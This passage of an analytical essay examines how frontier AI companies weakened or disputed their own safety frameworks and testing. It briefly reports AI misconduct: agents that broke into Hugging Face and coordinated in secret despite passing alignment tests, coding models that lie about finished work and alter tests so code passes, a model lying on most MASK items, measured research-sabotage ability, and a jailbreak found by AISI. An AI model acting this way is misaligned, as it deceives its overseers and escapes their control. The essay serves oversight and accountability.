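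That flaw exists only because of competition, since a company with no rivals could take more time for security if it needed to. Karnofsky's account is therefore closer to Kaplan's than it looks, because competition is a cause in both. Neither account rules out the simpler motive of wanting to keep selling models.

Hermle and Leicht predict that companies discard a rule when it is about to get in the way. Anthropic's withdrawal looks more like that than like the 2013 race model's prediction that leaders loosen their rules when a rival closes in. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls discussions of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. That was before OpenAI added its own competitor clause, so Anthropic wasn't copying OpenAI. It was also a year before the Pentagon's threat on the day of the announcement,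 although the board approved the final text only shortly before that day. By February 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

### Thresholds, security and absent governments

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and show governments the evidence. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and passing didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

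This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use test results to persuade a government. It is a weaker reason for dropping a pause pledge, because the old policy handled it quite well. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 was dangerous and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and would mostly encourage its rivals. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have spurred others to act. Both sides are guessing, because nobody has tried a pause at the scale either has in mind.

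Replacing the thresholds hasn't removed the ambiguity. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated research twice in under five months and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Chris Painter of METR worries that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

On security, Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest standard in the report, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly Level 4, and the RAND quotation doesn't establish that Level 4 is unachievable. The only support for that claim is Karnofsky's judgement that Anthropic couldn't reach Level 4 in time while continuing to develop models quickly.

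Anthropic's complaint about governments is partly right. It writes that safety has not yet gained traction at the federal level in the United States, where policymakers have turned towards competitiveness and growth. But the same announcement counts laws in California and New York and the European code of practice among its policy's successes, and Anthropic now addresses those legal requirements in a separate compliance document. These measures mostly require companies to publish and explain their rules. None of them requires Anthropic's rivals to pause when Anthropic would, the point on which its argument depends.

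Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it appears to be. Mowshowitz faults the company's leaders for rarely telling the public that a slowdown would be desirable if everyone took part. Karnofsky has also said that the lack of regulation had been apparent for some time by 2026. That lack may explain why Anthropic wanted to change its policy, but not why it did so in February 2026.

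### Pressure on the people who judge the models

Karnofsky has given one argument that doesn't depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have done the company extreme damage. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable judgment, but he disliked working under those conditions.

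This insider's admission is probably true, because insiders rarely admit this much and it makes his company look worse. His view that the judgment calls were reasonable is harder to rely on, since he advised on the policy and outsiders can't see what he saw. Mowshowitz looked at the published case for Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic was in practice already relying on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable.

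Karnofsky concludes from this pressure that a milder penalty will produce more honest assessments. One could equally conclude that the penalty should stay but someone else should decide whether a model triggers it, because people whose employer stands to lose a fortune shouldn't make that decision. Anthropic's rules on external review move slightly in that direction. Since version 3.2, the trustees can ask for a review at any time. Unless they do, none is required until a model crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic still decides when that has happened.

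### Did Anthropic break a promise?

On the narrowest reading, Anthropic did not break its pledge. The policy always allowed revisions, the board approved this one, and Anthropic published the new text with its reasons. There is no public finding that it trained or released a model when the pledge required a pause. Kaplan denied making "any kind of U-turn". Thomas accepts much of the criticism but maintains that the company has followed its published policies as they stood at the time.

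The case against Anthropic is mostly about what it led people to believe. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. He added that Anthropic had committed to setting, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions under which it would halt scaling beyond that level. That resembles the commitment Anthropic withdrew in March 2025, about seven weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model.

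Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of later. This account rests on his recollection alone, but people at Anthropic have conceded the general point. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Thomas says he was among the employees who made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement. Hubinger disagrees, saying he claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas also thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context.

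The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic and its staff used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to firm rules. Thomas agrees that the pledge played some role in recruiting but thinks a separate belief, that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, mattered more. He rejects the charge about voluntary commitments because he saw them as a way to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

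Anthropic's wording also counts against the narrow reading. Karnofsky writes of "implied" unilateral commitments, and in version 3.0 the company writes that its previous policy "committed" it to reducing risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. That overstates the old text, which had a competitor clause, but Anthropic can't easily describe a commitment in those terms and then deny having made it.

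Anthropic also could not release itself from the Seoul commitments by amending its own policy. The commitments make no exception for what rivals do, though they let each company set its own thresholds. Version 3.0 of the policy allows Anthropic to go ahead even when it judges the risk across the industry to be high.

Anthropic seems to have followed its rules for changing the policy and still broken its promise. A right to revise the policy allows the company to correct mistakes in the details. If it also allows the company to cancel the pause because pausing now looks like a large sacrifice, then Anthropic had only ever promised to pause when that required little sacrifice, which is not what its employees were telling people.

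Most of the critics think some version of Anthropic's decision was right, even though it broke a promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz knows of essentially nobody who wants the company to pause senselessly just because it said it would, and he thanks it for announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking the rule later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company wouldn't keep or a way out it would be tempted to abuse.

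They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as setting minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. Both would have required few resources. They worry most that other companies will follow Anthropic in dropping such a pledge without also adopting its Risk Reports.

Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to say "intending" where it used to say "committed", while Thomas prefers "committed to under this policy". Mowshowitz has also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever carries out a long and costly pause. The terms for changing the policy are much the same as before, and Anthropic used them to change it four times in the first five months.

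## Shortened, dropped and unreported tests

The frameworks cover capability thresholds in much more detail than testing time. OpenAI set no minimum testing time in its 2023 or 2025 framework, so it could cut months of tests to a week without breaking a rule.

### Why good tests are slow

Suppose Heron's developer wants to know whether it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Its testers start with elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. If Heron gets a difficult step right in one attempt out of fifty, a tester has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed in a single try, but an 87% chance of seeing at least one success in a hundred tries. Better prompts and tools may raise the success rate, but skilled people can take days to find them.

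The testers should also fine-tune Heron, or train it further on a small set of specialized examples. Thieves who had the weights could fine-tune it on laboratory protocols, so tests of the ordinary version may understate what the thieves' version could do. Each fine-tuned version needs its own data, training run and round of tests.

Trials that compare novices with and without Heron's help take the longest. If one novice in ten succeeds without Heron, the developer needs about 200 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to one in five. If the task is real laboratory work, each participant may need weeks.

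The developer also has to decide which version of Heron to test. It can start testing early on a checkpoint, a copy saved before training has finished, but further training may add new abilities. A careful developer would repeat at least some of the tests on the version it releases.

Automation speeds up some tests far more than others. Computers can run thousands of attempts overnight, but they can't recruit 400 novices or do all the thinking about how a clever attacker would use the model.

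### From months to days at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the company's preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

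Both sides agreed the testing was rushed but disagreed about whether it was good enough. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that rivalry influenced the date, although companies time launches for publicity even when no competitor is about to overtake them.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the week of GPT-4o's launch. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to products. Leike was a senior manager who made the complaint under his own name, but he was describing several years at the company and didn't single out the tests of GPT-4o.

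In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person then testing OpenAI's models said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

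The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. OpenAI spent part of those six months improving the model, and GPT-4 was a much bigger step from its predecessor than most later releases. Testers in 2025 could also reuse questions and software that did not exist in 2022. Still, a week is too short for a trial with hundreds of novices, and it leaves little time to fine-tune a model and test the result.

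The technology site The Decoder describes two more specific complaints about OpenAI's testing. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of finished models. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. The other complaint was that OpenAI mentioned in its safety report for o3-mini, a model it released in January 2025, that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

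Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that automation had let the company balance speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no common standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Automation is a good answer to the complaint that testers had days rather than months, because it does make many tests faster, but it doesn't explain why the fine-tuning results for newer models were missing. OpenAI could have answered the complaint about testing checkpoints by publishing scores for both a checkpoint and the finished model.

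OpenAI's replies make the basic facts more credible than eight anonymous sources could alone, because the company defended testing quickly and using checkpoints and did not deny doing either. The sources are less useful on the reason for the shorter tests, since a tester can know how many days he had without knowing why an executive chose the launch date. Both summaries of the Financial Times report link the shorter tests to competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals.

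Four days after that report, OpenAI adopted its 2025 framework, which included automated tests designed to keep up with frequent releases. Deeper reviews would supplement these tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. By the company's own account, its release schedule helped determine how it tested.

Comparable counts of testing days don't seem to exist for 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team. He said in October that the time between model generations was "measured in weeks", KSL reported. Testing time can differ from that interval, because testers can start before training ends. But a six-month test like GPT-4's would now span several model generations.

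Some of the newer evidence favors OpenAI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers, but gave it only a C+. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Developers may also cut back on testing for safety reasons rather than out of haste, as Anthropic did when it halted outside cyber tests that summer.

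Longer testing wouldn't help much if the tests measured the wrong thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, raised this problem in testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. He said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" but still coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Kokotajlo was relying on what OpenAI had disclosed about the incident, not first-hand knowledge. His example still shows that a model can pass its tests and then behave badly in a setting they didn't cover.

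### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it also stopped requiring staff to test for it before release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company said it would instead rely on its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations. The tests could have revealed a dangerous ability before anyone outside OpenAI had access to it, whereas monitoring starts only after release and may miss a propaganda campaign whose individual messages look harmless.

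OpenAI had rated GPT-4o and several later models Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. The timing fits Hermle and Leicht's prediction that companies drop rules that are about to constrain them. But OpenAI had also rated recent models Medium for biological and chemical weapons, and it kept that category.

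The AI researcher Oren Etzioni thought the change was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher at another organization found it reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its dangers are vaguer than those of a biological attack. This is a fair point, because the same ability may let a model talk people out of a conspiracy theory or into one.

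European officials were also loosening testing requirements. The latest draft of the European Union's code of practice had changed tests for disinformation risks from mandatory to something developers could choose to consider, and some members of the European Parliament objected. The people drafting the code weren't competing to sell models, so competition between companies can't be the whole explanation.

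Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation that September, and OpenAI itself returned to the risk in May 2026. A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

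The results weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure, because experimenters can compare a model with skilled people on a task that has a clear outcome. However, winning a donation is much easier than swinging an election, and the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. Such a study also needs human participants, so a team with less than a week would struggle to run one.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the 2025 framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but said he was happy overall to see the framework updated and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to update it.

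OpenAI may have kept testing fine-tuned models after it stopped promising to. The change mostly affects what outsiders can conclude when OpenAI publishes no results. If Adler was right about the old rule, the missing results for o3-mini in January 2025 raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken it. By that May the promise was gone, so leaving the same results out of a report would not have raised that question.

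### Missing and late system cards

If a company releases a model without a system card, it may have skipped the tests, or it may have run them and not published the results. Outsiders usually can't tell which. Skipping the tests is worse, because then nobody knows what the model can do. If the company ran them but didn't publish the results, customers and governments have to take its word for what the tests found.

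OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This was partly reasonable, because OpenAI had already published reports on models that were better at reasoning, and a weaker model is unlikely to introduce a new catastrophic danger. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4o, which did have a system card. Bogen complained that OpenAI and other companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful recent models. The company that wants to release a model also decides whether it counts as "frontier". OpenAI's explanation for not publishing a report doesn't show how much testing it had done.

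Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, it said that it had tested the model for safety and hadn't published a card because the release was an experiment. If that was true, only the publication of its test results was late. But calling the model experimental did not help people who were already using it.

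In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. The parliamentarians were right that the card was late, but the Seoul text calls for public transparency in general terms and sets no deadline for system cards. A delay of a few weeks therefore seems to violate the spirit of the commitments more clearly than the wording.

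xAI took longer to publish its results. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, then said publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release and on the same day as its full framework. Critics were right that xAI had published nothing at release, but it had probably done some testing.

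A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found "gaping holes (no AI R&D data)" in xAI's evaluations, meaning there were no results on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research. The institute also found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, so a bad result might not have affected whether xAI released a model.

The institute's evidence doesn't establish that xAI never tested for this ability. The institute relied mainly on public information up to 3 June 2026, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It also surveys companies to fill such gaps, but in 2026, for the first time, xAI did not respond.

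Competition can plausibly explain a late card even if the company did all its tests. If a rival is about to launch, a company could lose customers by waiting three weeks for staff to finish the card, whereas launching on time and publishing the card three weeks late would bring some bad press. Competition explains much less well why a card never appears or why a test is still missing a year later.

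### What insiders can and can't establish

Most of what the public knows about rushed tests comes from people who worked for the companies. Several more spoke out in October 2026, nearly all under their own names.

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After resigning, he wrote in an Atlantic essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary. He blamed a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up.

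Robinson argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down.

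His essay is good evidence that the person in charge of OpenAI's safety reports had come to think the company was moving too fast. The criticism also reflects on his own work, which makes it a little more credible. But the passages that attracted attention are about pace and culture, and don't mention any test that OpenAI skipped or result that it hid. It is also harder for a reader to check whether a culture is too optimistic than to check a date.

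Jacob Coxon, another witness at the New York hearing, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said that AI now writes most of the code at the AI companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". He could have seen this at Anthropic, but he was much less able to describe current practice elsewhere. He also predicted that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. His work at two leading companies makes that opinion worth hearing, but it is still a forecast rather than something he observed.

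Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, was more specific. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. By his account, Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed before the two had finished evaluating the proposals. Turner was describing a contract, not a dangerous-capability test, but he gave enough detail for Google to disprove his account if it was wrong. A complaint about rushed testing would be much stronger with the same kind of detail.

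Anonymous sources make reports of shortened or dropped tests harder to check. Readers of the Financial Times couldn't tell whether its eight sources had worked on the same model, or whether some were repeating what others had told them. Even well-placed staff may see only part of the process. One former OpenAI employee has said that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible. An employee in that position could report in good faith that a test was missing when another team had run it.

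People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. The New York City Council chose to subpoena Kokotajlo and Turner, who had both already left their companies over disagreements. The companies also sent representatives, who stressed the companies' focus on safety, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). These representatives were not a random sample either, since their employers had picked them.

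The companies have also discouraged former employees from criticizing them, so a former employee's silence is poor evidence that they had no complaints. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement to keep equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports his statement that he gave up equity so that he could criticize the company. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

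Some readers distrust the departing employees because of their money. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about Robinson's resignation, quotes a demand that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That would be useful, but money can either discourage criticism or make it easier. Former employees who still hold shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company, while those who have sold them can speak frankly without that risk. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people can be mistaken about how well a company tests its models.

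A possible grievance matters most for Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who worked on monitoring OpenAI's models and whom the company dismissed around 1 October 2026. Each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own account of the dismissals. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns.

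Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the three researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied leaking to the press, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

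OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which doesn't explain what the breach was. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, said the type of information was crucial to judging whether the dismissals were justified. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathizes with the three but concedes that the public facts fit anything from a pretext to serious misconduct. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, but without them outsiders can't tell which of the two accounts is right.

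The three researchers also wrote that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If so, worry about the pace of development extends well beyond people who have quit or lost their jobs. But the petition doesn't corroborate the reports about testing time, because employees can support a slowdown without believing that their own company rushed a particular test.

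The dismissals are weak evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models, but they could limit what anyone learns about its testing in future. An outside assessor who wants to know whether a test was rushed will have to ask the staff who ran it, and they have just seen a colleague lose his job after, by his account, talking to METR in the wrong way. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors and to clarify how staff may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and was finalizing contracts with assessors.

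## Releases checked against the company's own rules

When a company publishes both its framework and a model's system card, outsiders can check one against the other without relying on insiders. In four recent disputes, critics tried to do this and concluded that a company had broken its own rules. The Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog, pursued all four. Because it looks for violations, its case files can't show how often companies comply. It also wants someone other than the companies to write the rules, so its reading of a disputed rule is one side's argument.

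### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

The rule, in a table in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, lists four measures for a model rated High in cybersecurity: security controls, misuse safeguards before external release, misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", and work on better cyberdefence.

None of the four entries mentions autonomy, but in the risk column OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

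OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long computer tasks, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Altman called it OpenAI's first model to hit High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more hesitant, saying that the company applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model deserved it. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, and it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

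To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used a second model to monitor conversations for dangerous ones, and planned to ask heavy users of risky features to prove their identity. In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute still found a single message that got the model to give prohibited answers to about 78% of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each. The framework let OpenAI decide whether the remaining risk was small enough, and OpenAI judged that it was, though that judgement is open to question.

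The complaint is about the third entry in the list. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, so it could catch bad behaviour only after the fact. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. It also didn't argue that its internal use was too small to count. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones and to support their deployment. If the rule applied, OpenAI had more or less admitted that it hadn't met it.

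OpenAI argued that the rule didn't apply. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could seem to require these safeguards for every High cyber model before internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex did.

This reading has some merit. The safeguards are meant to address the danger described in the risk column, and if that danger arises only when a model can act alone for a long time, there is less reason to guard against it in a model that can't. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it may respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a misalignment report for any model rated High in any category, so it clearly saw autonomy and misalignment as connected.

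But the critics have the better reading. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and none about autonomy. OpenAI can also claim in a Safeguards Report that a model is unable to act alone, but it would still have to write the report and give its evidence, and it instead used that claim as a reason not to need the report.

In April 2025, before any release was in dispute, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and did not mention autonomy as a second condition.

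Mowshowitz, Adler and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, all rejected OpenAI's explanation. Mowshowitz wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the wording was not ambiguous and that OpenAI had violated its framework. He reported that Adler had investigated separately and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Calvin said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous rather than admitting it hadn't followed its plan.

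### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on its own reading of its rules, OpenAI needed good grounds for saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this capability, ten months after naming it as a subject for research. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

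OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure it. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to autonomy, which would have made the safeguards necessary even if OpenAI's reading of the rule was right.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, gave it multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and it solved none.

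Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than its predecessors, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm, as OpenAI's defence did. But Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, in short tasks inside a sandbox, and found that it rarely deceived anyone on its own initiative.

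So OpenAI probably broke the rule as written, though it may sincerely have intended a narrower one. The Midas Project made the fair point that a company which finds its rules unclear should clarify them before releasing a model. OpenAI instead published its clarification in the system card of the model in dispute. It promised to make its meaning clear in future versions of the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November. Meanwhile, the question came up again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month after that card, describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

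California's attorney general declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, so the break-in is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. But the February defence would be very hard to apply to the newer models, because they reportedly acted on their own for days.

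Johnston and others also thought the models involved might have reached the Critical threshold, which would have triggered OpenAI's pledge to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold suggested they had, but he admitted that the wording left room for doubt. One version requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most severe. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

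### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the model behind it

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted by Gallagher. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

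The comparison isn't quite fair because it sets a model using Deep Think against one running without it, so some of the gain may have come from the mode rather than the update. Still, a rise this large is hard to explain without a material increase in performance. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure whether a model can help make a weapon, but the commitment, as quoted, depends on performance in general, presumably because nobody knows in advance which dangers a more capable model will bring.

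Google released the update without discussing its safety, which Mowshowitz called "rather unacceptable". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

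A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this model all along. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible because Google can't have trained and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a week, which means the model must have existed when the update came out. But that doesn't prove Deep Think used it, and Google said it didn't.

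Google's two answers are compatible, but it's not obvious why Google needed more evaluations if those of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. If it did need more, its first answer left out the important part. The term "safety evaluations" could mean tests for biological and cyber dangers or checks on whether the model refuses rude requests.

The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, also requires Google to evaluate the model but doesn't mention publishing the results. If Google ran the right tests before 12 February, it kept this promise, even if it told the public little about them. The charge is therefore reasonable but so far unproven. The same gap between testing and reporting was an issue with Gemini 2.5 Pro the year before. Google could close the gap by naming the version of Gemini that Deep Think used and listing the tests with their dates.

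### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's full framework, dated 20 August 2025, contained a number that anyone could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. This lets testers tell a lie from an honest mistake.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI would have had to cut that rate by about 30% to meet the limit. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

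xAI made release depend on a score in tests of how a model handles forbidden topics in conversation, and its rule, as METR quotes it, has no exception for coding. A developer can have good reasons for not judging a coding model by the way it talks. OpenAI said such tests of GPT-5.3-Codex didn't reflect the real risks of a coding model, but it had not made the release depend on the results.

Such an exception doesn't make much sense on safety grounds either. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only talks. Honesty also matters in programming, because someone who can't read all the code a model writes has to rely partly on what it reports. Christopher Ehrlich, a programmer who used GPT-5.3-Codex to convert the 1989 game SimCity into another programming language, complained that the model, like all others,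 would "still lie about finishing work" and change tests so that its code passed them.

Rocket Drew of The Information reached the same conclusion as the Midas Project in an article headlined *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The article appeared the week California's governor signed SB 53, which would have made the framework binding. The law wasn't yet in force when xAI released the model, so it didn't apply to this breach, the clearest of the four.

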